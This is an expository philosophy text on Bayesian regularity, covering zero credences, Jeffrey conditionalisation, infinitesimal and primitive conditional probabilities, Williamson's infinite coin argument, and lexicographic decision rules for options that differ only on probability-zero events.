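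Lewis answers that an ideally rational agent never mistakes its evidence and so should conditionalise. If it kept a credence of 0.001 in having made a mistake, it would regard £1 as a fair price for £1,000 of insurance against mistakes, and an insurer could collect £1 after every observation and never pay a claim. Ordinary people do make such mistakes, and Lewis agrees that they should stop just short of conditionalising, so his defence covers only agents that never mistake their evidence.

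The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out how to stop short. Suppose someone glimpses the underside of a mushroom in poor light, and their credence that its gills are white rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Their credence that the mushroom is deadly is 0.9 given white gills and 0.05 given gills of another colour. Under Jeffrey's rule they keep these two conditional credences and give them new weights:

new(deadly) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

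Before the glimpse, the weights were 0.3 on white gills and 0.7 on other gills, and the person's credence that the mushroom is deadly was 0.305. Ordinary conditionalisation is the special case in which the weight on white gills rises to 1, which would raise that credence to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule also lets the person change their mind. If daylight lowers their credence in white gills to 0.1, their credence that the mushroom is deadly falls to 0.135.

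Jeffrey's rule does not determine how far a glimpse should raise a credence, so the 0.8 has to come from somewhere else. The rule also keeps the conditional credences fixed, as ordinary conditionalisation does for credences given the evidence. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that conditional credences should sometimes change, because an agent who learns that a proposition is true may also learn what makes it true. Although Jeffrey's rule stops observations from creating new certainties, it does not undo existing ones. As Lewis notes, it cannot raise a credence that is already 0. If someone gives "deadly" a credence of 0 overall, they give it 0 both with white gills and without, so no choice of weights will change the result.

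### Evidence with a credence of 0

Suppose the person who is certain that the die landed odd looks again and sees a four. They must now conditionalise on something they gave credence 0, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no new credences.

Lewis avoids this problem by requiring initial credences to be regular, so that an agent can conditionalise on any possible proposition. Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, objects that this gives no reason to avoid a credence of 0 in events on which one would never conditionalise. Hájek blames the formula. Given that the die landed even, the probability that it landed even is surely 1, whatever anyone believed beforehand. He also uses Émile Borel's example of picking a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere should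 be a half. But the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is 0.

Shrinking a thin strip around the equator can recover the half, but the answer depends on the strip's shape. Hájek points out that a strip wider in the west than in the east can shrink to the same equator and give an answer above a half. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov developed a more elaborate definition, which makes a probability conditional on the outcome of a whole experiment. The philosopher Michael Rescorla uses this definition to describe agents that later find reason to doubt their earlier evidence.

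Hájek prefers to treat conditional probability as basic, or "primitive", as the philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi did. On this approach the probability of *a* given *b* is not a ratio. It is a number in its own right, and the ordinary probability of *a* is its probability given a necessary truth. One of Popper's axioms links the two:

P(*a* and *b*) = P(*a* given *b*) × P(*b*).

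If P(*b*) is above 0, dividing both sides by it gives the usual formula. If P(*b*) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever value P(*a* given *b*) has, so an agent can have a definite credence given *b* while being certain that *b* is false. The person with the die can have credences ready in case it shows a four. Harper's *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals* uses Popper's approach to let agents revise evidence they have already accepted.

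Primitive conditional probabilities can free an agent from a mistaken certainty only if it meets evidence to which it had given a credence of 0. Someone who is certain that the mushroom is a paddy straw still gives a positive credence to a "death cap" result, because of possible mix-ups. The usual formula therefore applies, and their credence that the mushroom is a death cap stays at 0 after any number of such results. An agent will never meet evidence that frees it if there is always some other explanation to which it gives a little credence.

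### The agent that denies the Kennedy assassination

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that gives probability 0 to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it ran Kennedy's security in Dallas in 1963, it would send the bodyguards home because it would see nothing to guard against. The agent always finds another explanation, so immediately after the shooting it would decide that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded, and the body was that of a twin or an actor.

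The agent would then look for the people behind the hoax and keep failing to find them. Suppose it starts with credence 0.99 in a careless conspiracy, which each investigation has an even chance of exposing. It gives the remaining 0.01 to explanations that no investigation would expose, such as a perfect conspiracy. It therefore gives the first investigation a 49.5% chance of success. Each failure halves the odds that the conspirators were careless, so the agent gives the next investigation about a 4% chance of success after ten failures, and about a 0.005% chance after twenty.

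Armstrong suggests that even a perfect conspiracy would eventually seem less likely to the agent than a miracle, such as Lee Harvey Oswald firing and missing at the same moment that the president's head exploded from unrelated natural causes. If the agent looks for other miracles and finds none, it will settle on one that left no trace and will never happen again. From then on, although it still gives the truth a credence of 0, it expects almost exactly what everyone else expects, from the contents of the archives to the next historian's conclusions.

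The agent must have given the substitute explanation a credence above 0 from the start. An agent that also ruled out miracles and perfect conspiracies might run out of explanations, and would then need something like Popper's approach to continue.

A fixed false belief therefore does most of its harm while it still distorts the agent's predictions. Here that includes the hours before the shooting, when it was still possible to protect Kennedy. Later, being wrong about Kennedy does almost no harm, but only because the belief is about a single past event. Someone who is certain that death caps are harmless might learn to predict that people who eat them die, but attribute the deaths to some other cause. If they think that cause would kill them whether or not they ate the mushrooms, they may still eat them.

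Some bets on the past also remain dangerous. Suppose the agent is certain that nobody assassinated Kennedy, and a bookmaker offers to bet a penny against its house that somebody did. A referee will decide the bet from the historical record. Soon after the shooting, the agent might accept, expecting the hoax to come to light. Years later it should refuse, because it can predict the referee's decision as well as anyone. But if the referee were omniscient, the agent should accept at any time, and it would lose the house.

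There is no omniscient referee to settle bets about the past, but an agent can care about the past for its own sake. Suppose the agent must decide whether to release an old, harmless man who is in prison for helping to kill Kennedy. It agrees with everyone else about what he would do if released. But it is certain that he is not guilty of this crime, so it should release him even if that saves only a penny of the cost of imprisoning him, however bad it thinks it is to let an assassin go unpunished.

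## Why regularity fails when possibilities are infinite

An agent considering finitely many cases can always satisfy regularity. But suppose a dart is about to land on a line from 0 to 1, and the cases are the exact points where the centre of its tip might land. There are too many points for the agent to give each one a credence above 0.

### The dart

Two points cannot both have a credence above 1/2, because the dart lands on only one point and the two credences would add up to more than 1. Three points cannot all have a credence above 1/3, and in general fewer than *n* points can have a credence above 1/*n*. Every positive number is above 1/*n* for some whole number *n*. So we can list all the points with a positive credence by writing down any point with a credence above 1/2, then any further points with a credence above 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. Each stage adds only finitely many points,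 so the list eventually reaches every point with a positive credence.

Mathematicians call a set countable if all its members could appear on a list like this, even if the list goes on forever. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points between 0 and 1 are not countable. The list therefore leaves out almost all of them. The agent gives each omitted point a credence of 0, although the dart could land on any of them.

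The proof does not assume that the agent gives every point the same credence. If the agent does, that credence must be 0, because any positive credence would be above 1/*n* for some *n*, and *n* points would then have a total credence above 1.

Countable sets cause trouble only when the agent wants to treat their members alike. In a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, an agent can give the tickets credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all positive and adding up to 1. But if the lottery is fair, every ticket must have the same credence, which can only be 0. The tickets' credences then add up to 0, while the credence that some ticket will win is 1. This breaks countable additivity, the standard axiom that lets one add up the probabilities of an endless list of exclusive events. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024) recounts that de Finetti rejected the axiom for this reason and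 kept only the rule for adding finitely many probabilities.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives a more realistic case than the dart, since real darts have blunt tips and one could reply that nobody has a credence about exact points. Measurements of a physical constant leave a range of values open, and a scientist may think that the constant has some exact value in that range. For any *n*, the scientist can divide the range into *n* intervals that seem about equally likely. Any particular value lies in one of them, so the scientist's credence that the constant has exactly that value can be at most about 1/*n*, however large *n* is. Easwaran calls such propositions "minuscule" and thinks it would be bold to say that no rational agent can have credences in them or regard them as possible.

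### Infinitesimal credences

Lewis and Skyrms suggested in 1980 that minuscule propositions should have infinitesimal credences, which are above 0 but below every positive real number. The logician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that number systems called the hyperreals contain such numbers and still obey ordinary algebra. The proof starts with all the true statements about real numbers that a simple formal language can express, and adds the statements that a new number *c* is above 0, below 1/2, below 1/3, and so on. Any finite selection of these statements is true if *c* is a small enough positive real number. It is a theorem of logic that if every finite selection from a collection of statements can be true together, the whole collection can be too. So all of these statements are true in some number system, and *c* is infinitesimal in that system.

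In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg gave every point in the interval from 0 to 1 the same infinitesimal probability, while keeping the probability of landing in any ordinary stretch of the line infinitely close to its length. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2016), Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers defend a general theory of this kind. They measure the size of the set of whole numbers by an infinite number α, so each ticket in the fair lottery has a probability of 1/α. Any ten tickets have a probability of 10/α, and all the tickets together have a probability of 1. Some details depend on an arbitrary choice in the construction, such as whether α is even or odd. Odd and even tickets are equally likely to win if α is even, but the winning ticket is infinitesimally more likely to be odd if α is odd.

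An agent with infinitesimal doubts satisfies regularity, but it gets few of the benefits used to argue for regularity. It will refuse to pay £1 for a bet on *p* that can return at most £1, since even an infinitesimal doubt about *p* makes the bet worth slightly less than £1. But it will still stake any finite sum on *p* to win a penny. If its doubt is an infinitesimal ε, the expected loss is ε times the stake, which is also infinitesimal and so less than a penny.

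Infinitesimal credences also do not make an agent more open to changing its mind than credences of 0 do. Suppose an agent gives a proposition an infinitesimal credence and then learns something to which it gave an ordinary positive credence. Conditionalising divides an infinitesimal by an ordinary number, so the agent's new credence in the proposition is still infinitesimal. Easwaran points out that the agent can come to believe the proposition only by learning something else to which it had given a minuscule credence. An agent with credence 0 in the proposition can come to believe it in the same way if it has primitive conditional credences.

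An example from the mathematician Lester Dubins shows another difficulty. A coin toss decides whether a number comes from the fair lottery or from a machine that produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Suppose the number is 10. The machine had a 1/1,024 chance of producing it and the lottery only 1/α, so the agent becomes almost certain that the number came from the machine. The same happens with any other number. The agent therefore starts with a credence of 1/2 in the lottery and knows that this credence will soon fall to almost 0, even if the number does come from the lottery. Pruss argues that this counts against infinitesimal probabilities. Howson replies in *Repelling a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins* (2016) that conditionalisation is self-defeating in such cases. A defender of regularity who accepts this reply has to give up conditionalising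 as a general rule.

### Williamson's coin

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that some possible events must have a probability of exactly 0, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let *h* be the probability that every toss lands heads, and *r* the probability that every toss after the first lands heads.

Let *h* be the probability that a fair coin, tossed once a second forever, lands heads every time, and let *r* be the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. The first toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads and is independent of the rest, so *h* = *r*/2. But the tosses after the first are also an endless series of fair tosses, one second apart. They differ from the whole series only in starting a second later, which should not affect the probability, so *r* = *h*. Therefore *h* =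 *h*/2, and the only solution is 0. The hyperreals obey the same algebra, so no infinitesimal is a solution either.

Williamson supports the second equation with another coin, exactly like the first, whose tosses begin when the first coin is tossed for the second time. The new coin should be as likely as the old one to land heads every time, because the two series differ only in when they start. Its landing heads every time should also be as likely as the old coin landing heads every time from its second toss onward, because those two series happen at the same times. So the probability that the new coin always lands heads equals both *h* and *r*.

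Ruth Weintraub replied that the two series of tosses of the original coin differ physically. The later tosses occupy only some of the times that the whole series does, and this might affect the probability, much as heating a rod for longer makes it hotter. Parker (2012), in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, answers that we would ordinarily say both series last equally long, namely forever. The difference Weintraub describes comes entirely from the later start, and physicists assume that an experiment's starting time makes no difference by itself.

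Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, objects to the claim that the two events have the same structure. "Every toss lands heads" is true of one infinite sequence of results, while "Every toss after the first lands heads" is true of two, because the first toss can land either way. If each sequence has the same infinitesimal probability ε, then *h* is ε and *r* is 2ε. This agrees with the first equation, and Howson sees no reason to accept the second.

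Benci and colleagues think Williamson mixed up two models. They compare his argument to one about a fair lottery in which each ticket has a probability of 1/α of winning. If someone removes a ticket, each remaining ticket's probability rises to 1/(α − 1). Yet infinitely many tickets remain, so one could renumber them and give each a probability of 1/α again. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different ways of matching tickets to numbers. Similarly, they say, *h* in a model that starts with the first toss can equal *r* in a model that starts with the second, without *h* and *r* being equal within a single model.

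Parker (2019), in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, replies that both objections are about the mathematical representation, while Williamson's claim is about the coin. Lunch has nothing to do with winning the lottery, even though one can describe winning as "winning and having tuna for lunch, or winning and not having tuna for lunch". The result of the first toss is just as irrelevant to the later ones. As for the two models, Williamson's point is that any single accurate model should give the two events the same probability. Parker derives this from the premises that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and that the chance of an event (its objective probability in the world) depends only on those laws and local circumstances. If credences should match known chances, then they should also be the same for both events.

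The objections show that infinitesimal probabilities for endless runs of heads are consistent, but anyone who uses them has to assign different probabilities to at least one pair of similar runs. In *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* (2019), Howson accepts that probabilities then change when the series shifts in time, and adds that the changes are only infinitesimal, well within any empirical margin of error. This is a good defence of infinitesimals as a tool for calculation, but a weaker defence of regularity as a rule of rationality, because the rule would require an agent to be more confident in one run than in another even if the agent knew that the two coins were exactly alike.

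### Moving the target

Nobody can toss a coin forever, but Parker finds the same conflict in a single throw of a dart. A sequence of points starts at 0 on the line and moves right in steps of √2 − 1, or about 0.414, with any distance past 1 carried over to start again from 0. The first few points are 0, 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657 and 0.071. Because the step is irrational, no point repeats.

Shifting the set *X* of all these points by one step moves each point to where the next one was, so the shifted set is *X* without the point 0. The probability of hitting *X* is therefore the probability of hitting the shifted set plus the probability of hitting the point 0. If shifting a set never changes its probability, the probability of hitting the point 0 must be exactly 0. This argument adds only two probabilities, so giving up countable additivity does not block it. Parker first presents it with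 a round dartboard, where the shift is a rotation by one radian.

A defender of regularity can reply that *X* should be more likely than the shifted set, since it contains all the same points and one more. Parker answers by dividing the line into intervals so short that the part of *X* in each one moves to a place that doesn't overlap its old position. If none of these parts changed its probability, the total would not change either. So at least one part is more or less likely than its exact copy, although neither contains the other. The same is true of mirror images, because a shift along the line amounts to two reflections.

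Someone with no evidence favouring one part of the line over another might want to give equal credence to any two sets of the same shape. This is impossible with regular credences, but ordinary credences can do it, at least for sets simple enough to have a length, by giving *X* and all its parts a probability of 0.

Parker concedes that no known physical principle guarantees a perfectly symmetrical throw, and that sets like *X* may have no real chances. But philosophers introduced infinitesimals to deal with exact points and infinite lotteries. If such cases are too unrealistic to count against regularity, there is little reason to want infinitesimals.

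Some puzzles about symmetry do not depend on regularity. In a fair lottery over the whole numbers, drawing a multiple of four seems less likely than drawing an even number, since only some even numbers are multiples of four. Norton and Parker (2021), in *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, show that one can argue just as well that the two are equally likely. For example, swapping the numbers on the tickets should not matter in a fair lottery, and a suitable swap puts multiples of four on exactly the tickets that had even numbers. This is a problem for anyone who thinks such a lottery is possible, whether or not they use infinitesimals.

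### Larger spaces and richer numbers

Pruss (2013) proves in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* that no fixed set of probability values is enough for regularity in every case. Suppose the only available values are 0, 1/2 and 1, and there are three possible outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*. Consider the events of getting none of them, getting *a*, getting *a* or *b*, and getting *a*, *b* or *c*. Each event includes the one before it and adds a possible outcome, so regularity requires each to be more likely than the last, which takes four values when only three are available.

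The infinite version works the same way. We put all the outcomes in some order and, for each outcome *x*, consider the event that the actual outcome comes before *x*. If *x* comes before *y*, the event for *y* includes *x* and everything in the event for *x*, so under regularity it is more likely. Different outcomes therefore give events with different probabilities, and there must be at least as many probability values as outcomes. But Cantor showed that for any set of values, even an infinite one, there is a larger set. If there are as many outcomes as members of that larger set, probabilities drawn from the original set of values cannot be regular.

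This version relies on the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite sets, to order the outcomes. In *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (2012), Pruss reports a version that does not need the axiom. The values do not have to be numbers, as long as some count as greater than others. Hájek thought the theorem settled the matter against regularity.

Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts the theorem but denies that it refutes regularity. Pruss fixes the possible probability values before choosing the outcomes. Hofweber thinks one should start with the events and then choose a system of hyperreals large enough for them. Similarly, the natural numbers cannot measure the size of the collection of all natural numbers, but they are still the right numbers for measuring finite collections. A large enough system of hyperreals always exists, and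 it can give the events regular probabilities that are infinitely close to any ordinary probabilities they already have.

Hájek objects that a theory in which the range of possible probability values varies from case to case would be very different from Kolmogorov's. Hofweber replies that only the clause about this range has to change, so that probabilities take values in a suitable hyperreal system instead of the real numbers. The other axioms can stay if only finite additivity is required.

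Hofweber's reply works for any agent whose possibilities form a set, since a regular assignment then exists. But an agent might think that there could be any infinite number of stars. There is no set of all infinite sizes, so no system of numbers would be large enough for all this agent's possibilities at once. Fitting the numbers to the space also doesn't solve the symmetry problem, because Parker's argument about the shifted points applies to every regular assignment on the line, whichever numbers it uses.

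### Ordinary numbers with something added

Easwaran thinks infinitesimals solve the wrong problem, because an agent can regard one proposition as more likely than another without giving it a higher numerical credence. On his view, a description of an agent includes which cases it regards as possible, as well as its credences. An agent can give credence 0 both to the dart's landing exactly on the midpoint and to a contradiction, and still be more confident of the midpoint, because it regards only the midpoint as possible. Defenders of infinitesimals assume that any such difference must appear in the agent's numerical credences, which Easwaran calls the "numerical fallacy".

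Easwaran suggests one rule on which *p* is more likely than *q* if it has a higher credence, or if it is true in every case where *q* is true and in some others. With Williamson's coin, heads on all the later tosses is then more likely than heads on every toss, even though both have credence 0. A run of heads on the other coin is neither more nor less likely than either of them. Hyperreal credences cannot leave events unranked in this way, because one of any two different numbers is larger. Easwaran thinks they contain too much structure.

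He also argues that we could not calculate which infinitesimal to use for the endless run of heads. The hyperreals include infinite whole numbers, and for any such number *N*, the probability of *N* heads in a row should be 1/2ᴺ. Such a run includes all the ordinary tosses, so the probability of heads on all of those must be at least 1/2ᴺ. But for any infinitesimal, we can choose an infinite *N* for which 1/2ᴺ is larger. The probability would therefore have to be above every infinitesimal and below every positive real number, and no hyperreal is. The calculation fails because it uses the hyperreals to reason about the set of ordinary whole numbers, which does not count as a set within the hyperreal system.

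A theorist can still stipulate a value, as Bernstein and Wattenberg in effect did. Easwaran objects that an agent's credences depend on physical facts, which he argues could not give a credence in an ordinary proposition the structure of a hyperreal number. Proving that hyperreals exist also requires some form of the axiom of choice. *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox* (Pruss 2014) shows that anything like regular probabilities brings in enough of that axiom to prove the paradox, which is that a ball can be divided into pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size. Many mathematicians accept both the axiom and the paradox, so the result is more useful for showing how much regularity assumes than as an objection to it.

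Easwaran's own rule has trouble with darts too. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, compares the stretch from 0.1 to 0.2 with the stretch from 0.8 to 0.9. They have the same length, so an agent should be equally confident that the dart will land in either. Removing the point 0.2 from the first stretch should make it slightly less likely than the second, if every possible event is more likely than an impossible one. But the agent's credence in each is still 0.1, and neither contains the other, so the rule does not rank them. A rule that compares the agent's credences in the two stretches, given that the dart landed in one of them, also fails, because both are 1/2. Thong notes that one could treat such rules as sufficient but not necessary for greater confidence, though this would leave the account of how the agent ranks events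 incomplete.

Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular*, turns this into a more general problem, by proving that the following four claims cannot all be true:

1. Rational credences are real numbers.
2. A rational agent is more confident in one event than in another just in case the right relations hold between the events as sets, or between the agent's credences, conditional or unconditional.
3. If a rational agent's credence in *a*, given that *a* or *b* happens, is greater than its credence in *b* given the same thing, then it is more confident in *a* than in *b*.
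4. There are two particular, different ways of ranking the events in a lottery over the natural numbers such that, for each, some rational agent ranks the events in that way.

Various philosophers have defended versions of the claims about real numbers, sets and conditional credences, and Thong considers the claim about the two rankings at least plausible. The result does not show that rational agents need infinitesimals, because one could instead say that an agent's ranking of events contains information that is not in its credences or in the sets, or that only one of the two rankings is rational. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (DiBella 2022) works with rankings directly and defends a weak form of regularity for them that does not require a positive number for every possibility.

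### Agents with finitely many cases

Suppose an agent can read the dart's position only to twelve decimal places and has no opinions about anything finer. It has about a trillion cases and can give each one a credence of about one in a trillion. The proof about countable lists and the arguments of Williamson, Parker and Pruss don't apply to this agent, because they all need infinitely many cases. Nor does it need infinitesimals or Thong's lottery. If it is offered a bet that wins a penny when the dart misses a particular trillionth of the line, it should risk losing up to about £10 billion on a hit, but no more.

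People can think about infinite cases even though their instruments have limits, as the example of the physical constant shows. But if every proposition an agent can consider can be expressed by a finite sentence in some fixed language, there are only countably many of them, and ordinary numbers are enough for regularity. The agent can list the possible propositions, choose for each a case in which it is true, and give the chosen cases weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If its credence in a proposition is the total weight of the chosen cases in which that proposition is true, every possible proposition has a credence above 0. The agent cannot give every point it can name the same credence, but it can keep the differences small by giving these weights only a millionth of its total credence and spreading the rest evenly along the line.

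The infinite cases therefore refute regularity as a rule for every conceivable agent, but they do not justify certainty about a mushroom or the date of a battle. The agent gives an exact point on the line a credence of 0 because every positive real number is too large, whereas many positive numbers are small enough to be its credence that the mushroom is deadly.

Finite agents have a different problem with regularity. Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could satisfy it. To give credence 0 to contradictions and nothing else, an agent must know which sentences are contradictions, and some are too complicated for a finite agent to check. If it gives positive credence to every sentence it is unsure about, it will probably give some to a contradiction and break the rules of probability. If it gives 0 to a sentence that merely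 looks contradictory, it may rule out something possible.

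## Choosing when options differ only where probability is zero

An agent with credences about exact points on a line gives almost all of them a credence of 0, so it needs some way to choose between options that differ only at such a point. Hájek offers a choice between nothing and a free ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart lands on exactly 1/2. The ticket's expected utility is the utility of a million dollars multiplied by zero, so the two options tie. But taking the ticket weakly dominates getting nothing, because the agent is better off if the dart hits 1/2 and no worse off otherwise. Hájek thinks the ticket is better and that the example refutes expected utility theory as philosophers usually interpret it.

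He adds a version in which the agent's credence in the winning event is undefined. Some sets of points are so irregular that they have no defined probability, not even zero. A ticket that pays if the dart lands in such a set has no defined expected utility, so the theory doesn't determine whether to take it, even though taking it weakly dominates having no ticket.

The tie follows from the preference axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) sets out one of these axioms. If an agent prefers one option to another, there must be a way to divide the cases into finitely many groups so that the agent would still prefer that option if we changed what it gives in any one group. Suppose the agent prefers the ticket to nothing. However we divide the line, one group contains the point 1/2. If we change the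 ticket to pay nothing in that group, it never pays anything, and the agent no longer prefers it. Anyone who prefers the ticket must therefore reject this axiom.

### Keeping the tie

One could keep the axioms and give up dominance instead. Pruss (2022) suggests this in a blog post about infinite fair lotteries, for readers who do not share his view that such lotteries are impossible. It can then be rational to be indifferent between two options even though one is sure to turn out better. Pruss compares this to putting a price of zero on a game that pays a dollar if a dart hits the exact centre of its target.

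Suppose a fair lottery picks a positive whole number *n*, and a wager pays 1/*n* dollars. The agent has credence 1 that *n* will be above a million, so the wager's expected value is at most a millionth of a dollar. The same reasoning works for any number, however large, so the expected value is 0. An agent that goes only by expected value will therefore not prefer the wager to nothing, even though the wager is certain to pay something.

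*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima* proves that if an agent has a credence in every set of cases, as Savage intended, then whatever those credences are, some option ties with another that pays more throughout an event with positive probability. When there are uncountably many cases, the proof needs an extra axiom of set theory. Countable additivity removes these ties because it rules out fair lotteries over the whole numbers, but it does not help with Hájek's ticket, which pays at a single point. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, also notes that standard axioms for expected utility violate dominance when some possible states have probability zero.

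In another post, Pruss (2022) offers a possible counterexample to dominance. A spinner stops at a random point on a circle, and wager A pays an amount that depends on the point. For wager B, someone moves the spinner a fixed, irrational number of degrees after it stops, and then pays by the same rule. Every point was equally likely to begin with, so the move should make no difference. Yet under some payment rules, B pays more than A wherever the spinner stops. Repeating the move never brings the spinner back to where it started, so the points on the circle form endless chains. If we choose one point in each chain and pay according to how many moves the spinner is past it, B always pays one unit more than A.

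This is a good reason to be careful with dominance in general. But the rule for the spinner depends on infinitely many arbitrary choices, and the resulting payments have no ordinary expected value. Hájek's ticket pays one prize at one point, and nobody has described a symmetry that makes it equivalent to getting nothing.

### Breaking the tie by dominance

The simplest repair adds a second step to expected utility theory. The agent first compares expected utilities, and if they are equal, it rejects any option that another weakly dominates. Easwaran defends a similar view, on which the agent can still count a bet with an expected value of 0 as favourable because it might win and cannot lose. He does not try to give a complete theory of such bets.

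A complete theory would need more than dominance. The million-dollar ticket and a ticket that pays one dollar if the dart lands on exactly 1/4 both have an expected utility of 0. Neither dominates the other, so the two-step rule does not rank the million-dollar ticket higher.

The agent also cannot treat the two tickets as equally good. Suppose the million-dollar ticket is improved so that it also pays a dollar if the dart lands on 3/4. The improved ticket dominates the original, but the rule cannot rank either of them against the one-dollar ticket. If both were as good as the one-dollar ticket, they would be as good as each other, yet the improved ticket is better. The rule therefore has to leave some pairs of options unranked.

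Conditional credences settle some of these choices. Given that the dart lands on 1/2 or 1/4, the agent might think each point equally likely, in which case the million-dollar ticket is worth $500,000 and the other 50 cents. But in Thong's example of two equally long stretches of the line, one with a point removed, conditional credences cannot rank a dollar bet on the complete stretch above a dollar bet on the other.

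### Back-up credences

In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) give an agent a list of credence functions instead of one. The agent compares two options by their expected utility under the first function, which contains its main credences. If they tie, it uses the next function, and so on until one option has higher expected utility. Economists call the list "lexicographic" because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters match.

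Their example is a die that might come to rest on an edge. The agent's main credences give each of the six faces 1/6, and its back-up credences give each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays *v* dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. If *v* is slightly above 1, the agent prefers the first bet. If *v* is exactly 1, the main credences tie and the back-up credences favour the second, so no value of *v* makes the two bets equally good. A third function, giving each of the eight corners 1/8, could break ties between bets that are equal on both faces and edges.

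For Hájek's ticket, the main credences assign 1 to the dart's missing the point 1/2, and the back-up credences assign 1 to its hitting that point. If we measure utility in dollars, the ticket's two expected utilities are (0, 1,000,000) and those of taking nothing are (0, 0). The first values tie and the ticket's second value is higher, so the agent takes the ticket.

More generally, an agent never chooses a weakly dominated option if each possible case has a positive credence somewhere on the list. Suppose one option does at least as well as another in every case and better in case *k*. Its expected utility is then at least as high on every function, and strictly higher on any function that gives *k* a positive credence. The first function on which the two options differ therefore favours the better one. Such an agent can be certain, on its main credences, that the dart will miss 1/2, and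 still refuse to pay $1 for a bet that returns $1 if it misses.

The theorem assumes finitely many cases. On the line, each function can give positive credence to only countably many points, so even an infinite sequence of functions cannot cover every point. The agent can have back-up credences for a million points on which someone sells tickets, but not for every point. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (2016) handles infinitely many cases by starting from a separate set of preferences for each event. Its axioms ensure that the agent is never indifferent between all options on the supposition of a possible event.

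### What game theory uses them for

Suppose Ann and Bob each decide, without consulting the other, whether to sign a contract. They get $1 each if both sign, and nothing otherwise.

| | Bob signs | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann signs | $1 each | nothing |
| Ann refuses | nothing | nothing |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Both signing is an equilibrium, and so is both refusing, because if Bob refuses, Ann gets nothing whether or not she signs. But signing weakly dominates refusing, so if Ann is certain that Bob will refuse, her choice is like Hájek's choice between the ticket and nothing. If she has a back-up credence that Bob will sign, she signs. Bob reasons the same way, which rules out the equilibrium in which both refuse.

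Game theorists could get the same result by giving each player a small positive credence in every move. Blume and colleagues object that this is too restrictive. In an equilibrium where both sign, Ann should be able to have credence 1 that Bob will sign, and back-up credences let her do so while still considering what happens if he refuses. Their sequel, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, uses such credences to characterise two stricter kinds of equilibrium, perfect and proper. Game theorists usually explain these by imagining that players make rare mistakes. In proper equilibrium, worse mistakes are also much rarer than milder ones.

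A player can also use back-up credences to decide what to do after a move they had ruled out. Suppose a firm is certain that no rival will enter its market. By ordinary expected utility, every plan for responding to a rival is equally good, even one that would ruin the firm. Suppose also that its back-up credences are 0.7 that a large rival enters and 0.3 that a small one does. A price war would gain 10 against a small rival and lose 10 against a large one, while sharing the market gains nothing. If a rival enters and the firm cannot yet tell how large it is, the firm discards its main credences, which gave entry a probability of 0, and uses the back-up ones. The price war then has an expected utility of 3 − 7, or −4, so the firm should share the market.

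### One function with infinitesimals

Expected utility with infinitesimals is closely related to this approach. Each case gets a credence equal to (1 − ε) times its main credence plus ε times its back-up credence, where ε is infinitesimal. The ticket then has an expected utility of ε times a million, which is above 0. Any ordinary difference in expected utility on the main credences is larger than ε times any finite amount, so the back-up credences matter only when the options tie on the main ones. An agent with a third credence function can give it a weight of ε².

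Blume and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many cases, preferences that satisfy the same axioms can be represented either by a list of credence functions or by a single credence function with infinitesimal values. The single function is often easier to use because the ordinary formula for conditional credence applies to it, but the list shows more clearly which cases the agent considers only to break a tie.

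### Sets of desirable gambles

The repairs so far start with credences and add something. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, start instead with the gambles an agent would accept. A gamble gives the agent some gain or loss of utility in each case, within fixed limits. The agent's set of desirable gambles is coherent if it obeys four rules:

1. Every gamble that can win and cannot lose is desirable.
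2. The gamble that pays nothing in every case is not.
3. If a gamble is desirable, so is any positive multiple of it.
4. If two gambles are desirable, so is their sum.

The agent takes Hájek's ticket under the first rule, whatever probability it assigns to the dart hitting 1/2. The rule applies however many possible cases there are, so it covers a ticket on every point of the line.

The rules also forbid the agent to pay $1 for a bet that returns $1 if the dart misses 1/2. This gamble loses $1 at 1/2 and breaks even elsewhere. By the first rule, the agent desires a free bet that pays $1 at 1/2. If it desired both gambles, the fourth rule would make their sum desirable too, but the sum is $0 wherever the dart lands, and the second rule excludes that gamble. The agent therefore avoids weakly dominated purchases without having regular credences, and Zaffalon and Miranda conclude that probabilities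 need not be positive.

An agent's lower probability for an event is the upper limit of what it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens. Its upper probability is the lower limit of what it would accept to sell that bet. If the two are equal, they work as an ordinary credence. If they differ, the agent will neither buy nor sell the bet at prices between them.

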